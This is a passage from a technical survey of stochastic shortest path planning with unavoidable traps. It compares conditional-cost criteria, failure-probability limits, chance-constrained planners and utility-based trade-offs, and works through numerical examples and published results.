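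- (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.95 ≈ 1.05 for the first action
- (0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 3) / 0.95 ≈ 2.05 for the second.

The paper gives the second figure as 1.85, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the ranking. The first stage rules out the action with the negative cost, and the second stage picks the action that costs 1. If staying in the trap cost 1 per step, the ordinary expected costs would be infinite, but these two figures would not change.

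### Turning successful runs into a problem without traps

Dividing by the goal probability is enough to evaluate a single policy, but a planner needs a way to search through all of them. Kolobov and colleagues do this by building a second problem that contains only the successful runs:

1. Compute P* for every state, using the methods from the section on maximising goal probability.
2. In each state, keep only the actions that preserve P*, which are those with Σ T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′) = P*(s).
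3. Delete all traps.
4. Replace each transition probability T(s, a, s′) with T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′) / P*(s).
5. Find the policy with the lowest expected cost in the new problem.

Step 2 is safe because any other action would lower the agent's best remaining chance of reaching the goal, so none of the safest policies can take that action.

Step 4 applies conditional probability. The chance that the agent moves from s to s′ and later reaches the goal is T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′). Dividing this by P*(s), the chance of reaching the goal from s, gives the probability of that move among successful runs. The new probabilities sum to 1 because of the equation in step 2.

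Suppose an action leads with equal probability to two states with goal probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The state where the agent takes this action then has a goal probability of 0.6. The new transition probabilities are 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.25, so three quarters of the runs that reach the goal pass through the better state, compared with half of all runs.

This reasoning assumes that the agent achieves P*, which step 2 doesn't guarantee. In the icy-yard problem, walking back and forth between the hallway and the lobby keeps the goal probability at 0.6 forever but never gets the robot to the goal. The second stage fixes this if every action has a positive cost. Suppose each costs 1. In the new problem, crossing the yard leads to the goal with probability 0.6 × 1 / 0.6 = 1, so the cost from the lobby is 1. Going back to the hallway first would raise the cost to 3, and walking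 back and forth forever would make it infinite, so the robot crosses the yard.

Kolobov proves that this works in general, provided every run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost. The new problem then satisfies both standard assumptions, and each of its optimal stationary policies has the highest possible goal probability in the original problem. Value iteration therefore works from any starting estimate. Heuristic search also works, but needs optimistic estimates of both goal probabilities and conditional costs.

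Teichteil-Königsbuch arrived at the same update rule and implemented it in an algorithm called GPCI. On a Blocksworld problem and a Rectangle Tireworld problem, both of which have policies that always succeed, GPCI found policies as good as those from value iteration and LRTDP. It was also the fastest of four planners on the two grid problems with risky doors, because it spent no time optimising the costs of failed runs. But the largest problem in these tests had only 247 states, so the results are weak evidence of how well GPCI scales.

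### Counting failed runs until they enter a trap

A failed run can still use up money or fuel. Trevizan and colleagues include this spending in their criterion, "Min-Cost given Max-Prob" (MCMP), which counts the cost of every run until the agent reaches the goal or enters a trap. The agent may give up in the trap at no cost, so that costs don't keep growing there.

We can find the optimal policy by solving two linear programs. The first is the visit-count program from the section on maximising goal probability, which gives P*(start). The second uses the same expected visit counts x(s, a):

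- Minimise Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) over all non-goal states s and their actions a.
- For every non-goal state s, require Σ x(s, a) ≤ start(s) + Σ x(s′, a′) · T(s′, a′, s).
- Require Σ x(s, a) · T(s, a, goal) ≥ P*(start).
- Require every x(s, a) to be at least 0.

The inequality in the second line lets the agent give up at no cost, because it may act in a state less often than it arrives there. With an equality, the two-route example would have no solution. The agent enters the trap from outside with positive probability, and every action in the trap leads to another arrival, so the number of actions there would have to equal itself plus a positive number. The inequality allows the number of actions in the trap to be 0.

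The program allows the agent to give up in any state, but the constraint in the third line rules this out except in traps. The agent must reach the goal with the highest possible probability, and if it gave up while it could still reach the goal, it couldn't recover the lost probability elsewhere. Without this constraint, the minimum-cost plan would be to give up at the start. In the two-route example, the constraint forces the agent to take the long route every time, so the minimum cost is 10.

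We can also solve this version with a small change to the five-step method. We keep the first two steps, treat each trap as an exit with a value of 0, and leave the transition probabilities as they are. This method requires P* for every state the agent might visit, whereas the second linear program requires it only for the start state.

Trevizan and colleagues solve their planning problems with heuristic search algorithms that work on visit counts instead of state values. They report that these algorithms are up to ten times as fast as the best earlier methods, though the typical gain may be much smaller.

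A recent application shows why counting the cost of failed runs can be useful. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* studies how often an opponent has to interfere to make an agent's strategy break its requirements, for example by using gusts of wind to push a drone into trees. The opponent tries to cause failure with at least a required probability, using as few disturbances as possible on average. Each disturbance costs 1, and everything else costs 0.

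The opponent's goal is for the agent to fail. Its disturbances should count even in runs where the agent succeeds, which rules out conditional cost. Giving up at no cost also makes sense in this setting, because the opponent can stop interfering. The paper describes its setting as similar to MCMP and uses the same kind of linear program, with the required probability in place of P*(start).

In one of the paper's examples, the agent must reach the goal with a probability above 0.4. The opponent needs 1.1 disturbances on average to prevent this. It always interferes in the first state and does so in a second state with probability 0.2. Randomising like this can help when the required probability is below the maximum, as the next section explains.

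### An example where the versions disagree

The two versions can choose different policies even in a very small problem. Suppose an agent can take its main risk either early or late:

| | Early risk | Late risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before the risk | 7/3 | 4 |
| Probability of avoiding the trap | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Further cost to reach the goal | 3 | 0 |
| Cost of a successful run | 16/3 | 4 |
| Cost of a failed run, up to the trap | 7/3 | 4 |
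| Expected cost over all runs, up to the trap or goal | 10/3 | 4 |

Both policies reach the goal with probability 1/3, so we choose between them in the second stage, by cost. If we count only successful runs, the policy that takes the risk late is better because it costs 4 instead of 16/3. If we count all runs, the policy that takes the risk early is better. Its runs all cost at least 7/3, and the one in three that succeeds costs another 3, for an average of 7/3 + 1 = 10/3.

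The early-risk policy benefits from low-cost failures, like the policies in the previous section that seemed to cost less because they failed early. Those failures could make a planner choose a policy with a lower goal probability, but here the planner compares costs only among equally safe policies, so low-cost failures never lead the agent to accept extra risk.

Conditional cost has the opposite weakness, because it excludes the cost of failed runs. If every failed run of the late-risk policy cost an extra 1,000 on the way to the trap, the first version would still select that policy. That may be right for the wildfire drone, whose operator cares how quickly the successful drones arrive, but it would be a poor choice for a company that pays for the fuel on every flight.

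Neither version counts costs incurred after the agent enters a trap, so if a stranded robot blocks a corridor for the rest of the day, the modeller has to include that cost in some other way.

### The withdrawn theorem about large penalties

This example also disproves a theorem in the 2012 paper by Kolobov and colleagues. According to the theorem, every problem has a finite threshold for the penalty D above which minimising penalised cost gives the same set of optimal policies as their two-stage criterion, which counts only successful runs.

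Both policies in the example fail with probability 2/3, so their penalised costs are:

- Early risk: 10/3 + (2/3) · D
- Late risk: 4 + (2/3) · D

For every value of D, the penalised cost of the early risk is 2/3 of a unit lower than that of the late risk. Giving up at the start costs D, which exceeds the cost of the early risk when D is above 10. Minimising penalised cost therefore selects the early risk for every D above 10, while the two-stage criterion selects the late risk. With D = 500, for example, the penalised cost is about 336.7 for the early risk and 337.3 for the late risk.

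According to the paper's proof sketch, a high enough penalty makes every policy with a lower goal probability too costly to be optimal. This is correct, but it doesn't explain how the penalty ranks equally safe policies. These all have the same expected penalty, so their ranking depends on the expected cost they accumulate before reaching the goal or a trap. A large penalty therefore reproduces the second version of the criterion, MCMP, instead of the first. Planners who can find a penalty above the threshold can thus also compute an MCMP policy with ordinary minimum-cost algorithms.

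The web page for the paper by Kolobov and colleagues now has a correction: "Theorem 7 in this paper is wrong." It refers readers to the theorem in Kolobov's thesis described in the previous section. That theorem guarantees only that a large penalty leads to the highest probability of reaching the goal.

The original experiments didn't reveal the error, because the policies for all 21 test problems were optimal under both criteria. For tests on the same problems, the thesis reports only that the policies minimised penalised cost and had the highest goal probability.

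### Negative costs can leave no best policy

Both versions can fail if some actions have negative costs, meaning that the agent earns something by taking them. Kolobov gives an example in which the agent can go around a loop at the start any number of times, earning 7 each time. After leaving the loop, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3, at a further cost of 2 if it succeeds.

Looping doesn't change the probability of reaching the goal, so an agent that loops n times and then leaves is as safe as possible for every n. Its conditional cost is 2 − 7n, which falls by 7 with each extra loop, but an agent that loops forever never reaches the goal. No policy is therefore optimal. The second version has the same problem, because the visit count for the loop can grow without limit.

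Teichteil-Königsbuch nevertheless states that an optimal stationary policy always exists, even with negative costs. This is true if we compare only stationary policies that assign one fixed action to each state, because there are finitely many of them. In Kolobov's example, such a policy must loop either forever or not at all, so the best one leaves immediately at a conditional cost of 2. A policy with memory could loop exactly once before leaving, for a conditional cost of −5.

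Kolobov defines a separate class of problems that allows only these simple policies. Finding the best one is NP-hard because the class includes another NP-hard problem, finding the longest route through a network without visiting any place twice. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case. Kolobov's algorithms check every simple policy, and the number of these policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

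Strictly positive costs avoid these problems, and Teichteil-Königsbuch's algorithm requires them for every action outside the goal. If walking between the hallway and the lobby had zero cost, the robot could walk back and forth forever, and the second stage would no longer rule this out.

### Is a tiny gain in safety worth any cost?

The main objection to both versions is that they give goal probability absolute priority, so the smallest gain in safety outweighs any increase in cost, just as when we maximise goal probability alone. Roche and colleagues criticise S3P because its strict priority doesn't let a human operator control the trade-off between safety and efficiency.

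The priority also means that small errors in the model can change which policy is chosen. In the example with the early and late risks, cost matters only because both goal probabilities are exactly 1/3. If new data raised the estimated goal probability of the late risk to 0.3334, both versions would choose it, even if it cost a million. When engineers estimate probabilities from data, exact ties between risky policies are unlikely, so the second stage may have little effect. The second stage is more useful when policies face the same risk but differ in cost, such as when a robot can approach the same icy yard by a short corridor or a long one.

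Rounding can also change which policy the planner chooses. Step 2 of the method for successful runs checks whether an action preserves P* exactly, but most solvers only approximate P*, so the planner has to treat values as equal if they are close enough. In one version of the delivery robot example, one lift ride in a million drops the robot down the shaft. A trip takes about ten rides, so the robot's goal probability is about 0.99999 by lift, compared with 0.999 by the stairs, a difference of 0.00099. With a tolerance of 0.001, the planner would treat the two as equally safe and choose the stairs, because they cost much less. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it would choose the lift.

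Kolobov and colleagues defend the strict priority for cases where no finite cost for failure is acceptable. Their example is climbing Mount Everest. No plan can rule out a fatal accident, and the climbers may regard the cost of dying as infinite. They would still prefer the lowest-cost plan among those with the best chance of success.

The example is less convincing than it looks, because the criterion maximises the probability of reaching the summit. A climber who turns back alive and can't try again therefore counts as a failure, just like one who dies. Suppose a storm is coming, and a climber who continues is equally likely to reach the summit or die. Turning back is safe but rules out another attempt. Under this criterion the climber should continue, because the probability of reaching the summit is 0.5 instead of 0. If we changed the goal to getting home alive, the safest plan would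 be never to start the climb.

The defence works better for the reactor shutdown, where missing the goal is the disaster and the operators can't turn back. But a planner that follows the criterion literally would still spend any amount of money to lower the risk by one in a billion.

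## Setting a limit on the probability of failure

A failure limit is an upper bound on the probability that the agent doesn't reach the goal. With a limit of 10 percent, for example, the planner finds the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that fail in at most 10 percent of runs. Nobody has to assign a cost to failure, as the penalty D requires. A tiny gain in safety also doesn't justify an unlimited increase in expected cost, as it does when goal probability has absolute priority.

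To keep the expected cost finite, we stop counting cost when the agent reaches the goal or enters a trap. In the two-route example, the long route then costs 10 and fails with probability 0.05, while the short route costs 2 and fails with probability 0.20. If the probability of failure may not exceed 0.10, the short route is too risky and the long route is safer than necessary. The best policy takes the long route with probability 2/3 and the short route with probability 1/3. It fails with probability 2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.10 and has an expected cost of 7.33. A planner that isn't allowed to randomise must take the long route every time, at a cost of 10.

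| Failure limit | Probability of taking the long route | Expected cost | Expected cost without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | No policy meets the limit | – | – |
| 0.05 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 2/3 | 7.33 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 1/3 | 4.67 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The lowest limit that any policy can meet is 1 − P*(start), which is 0.05 here. Only the safest policies meet that limit, so the criterion is then the same as MCMP from the previous section. When traps are avoidable, some policy meets a limit of zero, but a higher limit may still lower the expected cost a lot. The delivery robot with the harmless lift has an expected cost of 20 if it must never fail. With a limit of 0.0005, it can take the stairs on half of its trips, and its expected cost falls to 11.

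### The linear program

We can find the best policy with a linear program over the expected visit counts x(s, a). If L is the failure limit, the program is:

- Minimise Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) over all states s except the goal and the traps, and their actions a.
- For each of these states, require Σ x(s, a) = start(s) + Σ x(s′, a′) · T(s′, a′, s).
- Require Σ x(s, a) · T(s, a, goal) ≥ 1 − L.
- Require every x(s, a) to be at least 0.

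This program differs from the one for MCMP in two ways. It has 1 − L in place of P*(start), and its second line has an equality in place of the inequality that let the agent give up in any state at no cost. That freedom was harmless in MCMP, where the agent had to reach the goal with the highest possible probability. With a limit of 0.5, it would let the agent take the short route in 62.5 percent of runs and stay at home in the rest, which meets the limit at an expected cost of 1.25. The equality forces the agent to keep going until it reaches the goal or a trap, so it takes the short route every time, at a cost of 2.

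The best policy needs to randomise in at most one state. If a linear program like this has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be at least 0. This program has one constraint for each state and one for the failure limit. Every state the agent visits needs at least one positive count, so at most one state can have two. In that state the policy may choose randomly between two actions, and in every other state it takes a fixed action.

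### Is a random choice acceptable?

For a company that sends out 300 vehicles, randomising causes no difficulty. It sends 200 by the long route and 100 by the short one, and expects 10 + 20 = 30 failures, which is exactly the 10 percent limit. A single traveller may see this differently, because after the coin toss the risk is either 5 or 20 percent, and 20 percent is twice the limit. The policy meets the limit only if we calculate the risk before the toss.

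The same question arises when an agent learns from repeated trips. In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, a warehouse robot can drive through a zone where people are picking goods or take a detour around it. Contact ends the run, and the robot must keep its probability within a limit. The robot adds a cost for risk to each route. It raises this cost after a run with a contact and lowers it slightly after one without, so it switches between routes from run to run.

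For limits from 0.30 down to 0.02, the average contact rate stayed within the limit, although individual test instances could exceed it. Switching also lowered the robot's expected cost at intermediate limits, because the map had no route of intermediate risk. The expected cost was 25.49, compared with 29.35 for the best single deterministic policy that met the limit.

### Searching for the right price

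*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011), which first appeared in 2005, is an early treatment of failure limits in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from experience. Geibel and Wysotzki limit the probability of entering an "error state", such as a temperature at which a chemical plant explodes. They argue that the plant's yield and the harm from an explosion don't belong on one scale if people may die. Using a large negative reward for an explosion would also leave the operators without any figure for the risk. They credit Fulkerson, Littman and Keim with a 1998 sketch of a related idea, finding a minimum-cost plan that reaches the goal with at least a required probability. Requiring a minimum probability of reaching the goal is equivalent to limiting the probability of error if every run ends in either the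 goal or an error state.

Their main technical step is to write the risk as an expected cost. The agent incurs a separate cost of 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, so the expected total of this cost equals the probability of an error. The agent can then learn the risk with the same methods it uses for ordinary costs and rewards.

The algorithm maximises a weighted sum, ξ × value − risk. It starts with ξ = 0, which gives the policy with the lowest risk and shows whether any policy can meet the limit. It then raises ξ in small steps until the risk exceeds the limit. If the algorithm discounts value and risk equally, this is the same as subtracting a penalty of 1/ξ for an error and lowering the penalty at each step.

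Geibel and Wysotzki tested this on a grid of 36 cells, 11 of them error states, where a move fails to go in the intended direction with probability 0.21. They limited the probability of reaching an error state to 0.13 from each of the remaining cells. The lowest-risk policy met this limit everywhere and had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest average value, 0.46, exceeded the limit in two cells. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with an intermediate policy that met the limit everywhere. They also applied the algorithm to a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the probability that the tank level or the concentrations leave their permitted ranges must stay small.

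Geibel and Wysotzki consider only deterministic policies, partly because they want the agent's behaviour to be predictable. With this restriction, a search over penalties can miss the lowest-cost solution. In the two-route example with a limit of 0.10, the algorithm would keep the long route until the penalty fell to 53.3. The short route would then exceed the limit, so the algorithm would return the long route at a cost of 10. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) raises a different objection, that the agent has to enter error states, such as car collisions and helicopter crashes, repeatedly to learn the risk.

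CARL, the algorithm in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025), also searches for a penalty, but then mixes the policies that tie for best under it. It minimises one expected cost while keeping the expected values of others, such as fuel or waiting time, within limits. A failure limit fits this format if each failed run adds 1 to a separate cost.

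For each price λ, CARL solves an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem in which failure costs λ, then subtracts λ times the limit. The result is never higher than the true minimum cost, so CARL looks for the λ that makes it as high as possible. With a limit of 0.10, the two routes give these values:

| Price λ | Long route, 10 + 0.05λ − 0.10λ | Short route, 2 + 0.20λ − 0.10λ | Smaller value |
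|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 53.3 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| 100 | 5 | 12 | 5 |

The smaller value peaks at λ = 53.3, where the two routes tie. The agent also switched routes when the penalty D reached this number. It is the rate at which the expected cost falls as the operator loosens the limit, so allowing one more failure per hundred runs saves about 0.53 per run. Both routes are optimal at this λ, and CARL solves a set of linear equations to find the mixture that meets the limit exactly, which takes the long route with probability 2/3.

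Searching over penalties can be faster than solving the whole linear program because each penalty gives an unconstrained problem, for which fast heuristic search exists. CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark problems within 30 minutes each, while the best earlier methods solved 808. On the problems it solved, it tried 6.7 penalties on average and never more than 30. On one Exploding Blocks World problem that limited the expected number of destroyed blocks, CARL succeeded in all 30 attempts and the earlier methods in none.

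CARL did worse when limits were very tight. In a domain where a printer's components may jam, an older method was faster at low limits on failed components, because its cost estimates took the limits into account and CARL's didn't. The benchmarks also still need penalties, because Schmalz and Trevizan handle traps with give-up actions, and the user has to specify a penalty for each type of cost. If the cost that the planner minimises includes a high penalty, the agent may be much safer than the limit requires.

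### Chance-constrained planning

Robotics researchers often call failure limits "chance constraints". *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) gives a typical definition. Each state has a probability of failure, the plan covers a fixed number of steps, and the probability of failing at any point must stay within a "risk budget". The aim is to find the best deterministic policy that stays within this budget. A required goal probability is a special case, in which the risk budget is 1 minus that probability.

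A problem can have more than one limit on the probability of failure. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023), which is about planning the behaviour of autonomous vehicles, gives each type of risk its own failure probabilities and its own limit. A car could then have a strict limit for collisions and a looser one for missing an exit. The planner represents the possible plans as a graph in which different histories can lead to the same state, so the search space is much smaller than a tree with a separate branch for every history.

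Agents often don't know exactly which state they are in. Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016) derive the risk that such an agent runs by continuing with its plan. Their algorithm, RAO*, searches forward from the start with optimistic estimates of both the plan's value and its risk. It discards any branch whose risk is too high even by the optimistic estimate. They demonstrate it on restoring a power supply and on autonomous agents that carry out scientific work.

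Hong and colleagues (2021) applied chance constraints to aircraft routing in *An Anytime Algorithm for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. As Roche and colleagues describe it, the algorithm minimises expected cost over a fixed number of steps while limiting the probability of entering a set of undesirable states. It quickly finds a cautious plan that meets the limit, then uses any remaining time to reduce the plan's expected cost, so an operator who has to decide soon can stop it early. Because costs stop accumulating when the aircraft enters an undesirable state, early failures can still lower a plan's expected cost, but the limit caps the probability of such failures.

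### What the limit allows later

A limit set at the start applies to the probability of failure before the agent acts. That probability changes during the run as the agent learns which risks it has survived.

Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the agent has to make a crossing on which it fails with probability 0.05. If it gets across, the probability that it fails later can be at most (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.053. The crossing uses up half the limit even when the agent survives it. An agent that planned again with a fresh limit of 0.10 after the crossing could have a total failure probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145. Over ten stages with a failure probability of 0.10 at each, it would fail about 65 percent of the time.

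A limit at the start also allows very high risks in unlikely situations. If a storm forces a drone into a narrow valley once in a hundred flights, and half of the drones in the valley crash, this adds only 0.005 to the probability of failure calculated at take-off. The plan may be well within a limit of 0.10, even though a drone in the valley faces a risk five times as high as the limit.

Geibel and Wysotzki allow a stricter rule, in which the limit applies from every state of interest. This protects the drone in the valley if it has a safer way out. If it doesn't, and the drone can't be guaranteed to avoid the valley, no policy meets the limit. The stricter rule can also make the objective ambiguous, because the best deterministic stationary policy for one state may differ from the best one for another.

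Even a limit that applies only at the start makes planning harder, because the risk that the agent can accept in one state depends on how much risk the plan takes elsewhere. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) says that this dependence is why earlier algorithms needed strong heuristics or could handle only relatively small problems, with up to millions of states. Using the same penalty for failure in every state removes the dependence, since the planner can weigh each state's risks against that penalty. But if the policy must be deterministic, there may be no penalty that leads to the best one. Schmalz and Trevizan describe a planner of this kind, by Hong and Williams, which first finds the best penalty and then has to go through deterministic policies one by one.

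### Limiting failure while counting only successful runs

So far we have counted the cost of a failed run up to the point where it enters the trap. If an operator cares only about how quickly successful runs reach the goal, the natural objective is conditional cost, which averages over successful runs only. In 2024, Otsubo combined a limit on the probability of failure with both ways of counting costs.

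Otsubo tested the method on a robot that must avoid two obstacles and the walls of a room. Under the safest policy, the robot usually took a long detour and collided in 9 of 100,000 simulated runs, with a conditional cost of 19.34. With a failure limit of 0.05, it more often took a shorter path past one of the obstacles. The conditional cost fell to 16.10, and the robot collided in 3,014 runs, or about 3 percent.

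The robot used only part of the limit, probably because Otsubo's method overestimates the probability of failure. The method replaces that probability with a discounted count of the steps the agent spends away from the goal, which is easier to handle. Even a successful run adds a little to this count. If each unit of cost is one step, successful runs add about 1.5 percentage points at the test's discount factor of 0.999, which is most of the gap between 3 and 5 percent. The method never underestimates the probability of failure, and the error disappears as the discount factor approaches 1.

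The choice of costs also affected the type of failure in the test. When the cost after hitting a wall was 100 instead of 1, the policy whose cost calculation included failed runs no longer hit walls, but it hit obstacles in 3,083 runs instead of 2,764. The policy whose cost calculation included only successful runs still hit a wall in 264 runs.

In August 2026, Roche and colleagues proposed the same objective, minimum conditional cost with a required goal probability, and an exact algorithm for a restricted class of problems. The linear program from earlier in this section doesn't handle this objective, because visit counts show how often the agent incurs each cost but not whether the run later succeeds. The method for the safest policies avoided this difficulty by reweighting the transitions with P*, which worked because the agent had the same chance of success from a given state under every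 remaining policy. Under a failure limit, that chance depends on what the agent does next.

### When to take the risk

Roche and colleagues use a problem with a single decision to show that the best policy may have to depend on the cost accumulated so far. An agent can try to reach the goal in two ways. A safe try costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.1, and the agent can try again after a failure. A risky try costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6, but if it fails, the agent ends in a trap.

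Suppose the required goal probability is 0.8. An agent that makes only safe tries is certain to succeed eventually, but this costs 50 on average. A single risky try is cheap but fails too often. The agent can combine the two in several ways:

| Policy | Goal probability | Conditional cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make safe tries until one succeeds | 1 | 50 |
| Make the risky try at once | 0.6 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin at the start between these two | 0.8 | 31.6 |
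| Before each try, choose the safe one with probability 10/11 | 0.8 | 26.0 |
| Make up to seven safe tries, then the risky one | 0.809 | 24.3 |
| Make up to six or seven safe tries, chosen at random at the start, then the risky one | 0.8 | 23.4 |

A stationary policy must use the same probabilities at every try, and its lowest possible conditional cost is 26.0. The agent can get a lower conditional cost by waiting until seven safe tries have failed, even though this policy is slightly safer than required. Six safe tries would not meet the requirement, because the goal probability would be only 0.787. Choosing seven tries with probability 0.59 and six with probability 0.41 meets the requirement exactly and has the lowest conditional cost of all.

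Waiting changes which runs fail but doesn't reduce the expected cost over all runs. Every policy in the table with a goal probability of exactly 0.8 makes five safe tries on average and takes the risk in half of all runs, so its expected cost is 5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 25.5. If the agent takes the risk late, all the failures happen in runs that have already cost 30 or more, and conditional cost leaves these runs out. Conditional cost therefore favours late, high-cost failures, whereas expected cost with a penalty can favour early, low-cost ones.

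The example also shows that the agent can take a risk above the limit later in a run. After seven failed safe tries, it takes a risk of 0.4 under a limit of 0.2. The limit allows this because only 48 percent of runs get that far. If the agent made a new plan after every failed try, ignoring the tries so far, it would face the original problem each time and choose a safe try again. It would never take the risk, and its average cost would be 50.

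If the agent has spent r so far, the expected cost of its successful runs, with failed runs counted as zero, is r times its probability of success from here on, plus the expected remaining cost, counted the same way. The calculation uses nothing else about the past, so a cost-dependent policy can do as well as one that remembers the whole run.

### Computing the best cost-dependent policy

The algorithm assumes that all costs are positive whole numbers and that no run may exceed a fixed budget B. The planner replaces each state with up to B + 1 copies, one for each possible amount spent, and treats a run that exceeds the budget as a failure. Because every action increases spending, the agent can never return to an earlier copy. The planner can therefore work backwards from the highest spending and compute each value once.

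Three nested calculations find the best policy:

1. The outermost guesses the lowest conditional cost, λ. It looks for the policy that meets the required goal probability and minimises the expected cost of successes minus λ times the goal probability. If the minimum is below zero, the guess was too high, and the conditional cost of the policy just found becomes the new guess.
2. For each guess, the next calculation adds a bonus μ for success and adjusts it until the policy just meets the requirement.
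3. For each bonus, the innermost works backwards through the copies. A run that reaches the goal counts as its total cost minus (λ + μ), and a failed run counts as zero.

Suppose the agent in the retry example has a budget of 50, which is also the algorithm's first guess for λ. After six failed safe tries it has spent 30. One more safe try before the risky one would raise its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.64 and add 4.34 to the expected cost of successes, so the extra try is worth making if the reward for success exceeds 4.34/0.04 = 108.5. With a bonus of 58.5, λ + μ is 108.5, so six and seven safe tries are equally good. Mixing them gives a goal probability of 0.8 and a conditional cost of 23.4. With 23.4 as the next guess, the bonus rises to 85.1, the mixture stays the same and the algorithm stops.

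An optimal policy needs to mix at most two deterministic cost-dependent policies, and the agent can choose between them once, before it starts. But the policy is optimal only among those that stay within the budget, B. A battery or a deadline may determine B. Otherwise the operator has to choose it, and a low value can make avoidable traps unavoidable. A high value requires a lot of memory, since the number of copies of each state grows in proportion to B. In the largest test, 3,300 states became 1.5 million.

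### Results on 16 problems

Roche and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine Triangle Tireworld problems and seven River problems. In River, an agent has to cross a river, either by walking to a bridge or by going through the water, where the current may push it towards a waterfall. They compared the algorithm with S3P, which minimises conditional cost among only the safest policies, and with a constrained planner that minimises expected cost plus a penalty for failure. They ran the constrained planner with four penalties and kept the result with the lowest conditional cost.

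The table gives the reduction in conditional cost compared with S3P. Each average covers 20 evenly spaced values of the required goal probability, and each range shows the lowest and highest figures across the problems.

| Domain | Constrained planner, average | New algorithm, average | New algorithm, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Tireworld | 0–7% | 10–23% | 28–60% |
| River | 0–40% | 23–50% | 45–61% |

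The new algorithm had the larger average reduction in conditional cost on every problem and solved each in under five seconds, while the constrained planner took up to 51 seconds. On one River problem with a strong current, the constrained planner found no improvement over S3P, but the new algorithm reduced conditional cost by 23 percent on average.

In Tireworld, the paper's averages show the advantage shrinking as flat tyres become more likely, although the paper states that it grows. On the problem with 25 rows and no extra spare tyres, the two methods differed by 19 percentage points when each move caused a flat with probability 0.2, but by only 10 points when the probability was 0.5.

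The averages also overstate the cost reduction for a cautious operator, such as one who requires a goal probability of 0.95. The lowest possible conditional cost never rises as the required goal probability falls, so the largest reductions come from the weakest requirements, under which most runs may fail.

Neither rival planner was designed to minimise conditional cost under a failure limit. S3P always chooses the safest policy, and the constrained planner includes failed runs in its cost. Roche and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may seem unfair, but say this "is precisely the point", because they know of no existing planner with this objective. They also argue that conditional cost is the right measure for tasks such as the wildfire mission.

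This answer justifies the measure for such tasks, but Otsubo's 2024 method already had the same objective, and it also tracked past spending and mixed deterministic policies. The paper doesn't cite or compare against that method, so the experiments don't show how much the exact algorithm improves on Otsubo's approximation.

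## Trading goal probability against cost with a utility function

An operator who sets a failure limit must choose an acceptable level of risk before knowing what it costs to stay within the limit. In *GUBS* ("goals with utility-based semantics"), Freire and Delgado (2017) propose scoring every possible run by both its cost and whether it reached the goal. The planner then maximises the expected score, so it can accept a slightly lower goal probability if doing so reduces cost enough.

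The main example is a person who wants to cross a river that flows towards a waterfall. The person can walk upstream, at a cost of 1 per metre, and then swim. Each stroke moves them forward with probability 0.8, and otherwise the current carries them one metre closer to the waterfall. They drown if they reach it. There is a safe bridge 10,000 metres upstream.

The paper does not specify the river's width. If crossing took five successful strokes, a swimmer who started 20 metres above the waterfall would have about a 1 in 21 billion chance of drowning. A safety-first planner would still have the swimmer walk 10,000 metres to remove that risk. So would a planner that minimises expected cost, if drowning has infinite cost, because the trap is avoidable. Freire and Delgado argue that a small increase in risk should be acceptable when it saves this much walking.

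### From runs to policies

GUBS starts with preferences between single runs. A run that reaches the goal is better than one that doesn't, whatever their costs. If both reach it, the one with the lower cost is better.

These preferences don't rank policies, because a policy can lead to many different runs. Expected utility theory ranks policies by treating each one as a lottery over runs. It assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences don't form cycles. It also assumes that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which is better, and that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery that mixes A and C is better than B. An agent whose preferences satisfy these assumptions acts as if it gave each run a score and maximised the expected score.

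Safety-first criteria violate the last premise. Let A be reaching the goal at a cost of 2, B reaching it at a cost of 10, and C failing. A safety-first planner chooses B over any lottery between A and C, even if the chance of C is one in a billion.

In GUBS, a run with total cost C has the score

u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it doesn't.

The utility u falls as cost rises but must stay between a minimum Umin and a maximum Umax. If the bonus K is larger than Umax − Umin, every successful run scores more than Umin + (Umax − Umin) = Umax, the most a failed run can score. If every action in a trap has a positive cost, a failed run has infinite cost and scores Umin, so any positive K is enough.

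This guarantee applies to runs, not policies. A policy with a lower goal probability can still have a higher expected score if its successful runs cost much less.

### Scoring the two routes

Suppose u(C) = exp(−0.1 × C). A free run then has a utility of 1, a run that costs 10 has a utility of 0.37, and a run that ends in the trap has a utility of 0. The expected scores of the two routes are:

- Long: 0.95 × (exp(−1) + K) = 0.349 + 0.95K
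- Short: 0.8 × (exp(−0.2) + K) = 0.655 + 0.8K

| K | Long route | Short route | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 0.655 | Short |
| 1 | 1.299 | 1.455 | Short |
| 2 | 2.249 | 2.255 | Short |
| 3 | 3.199 | 3.055 | Long |
| 10 | 9.849 | 8.655 | Long |

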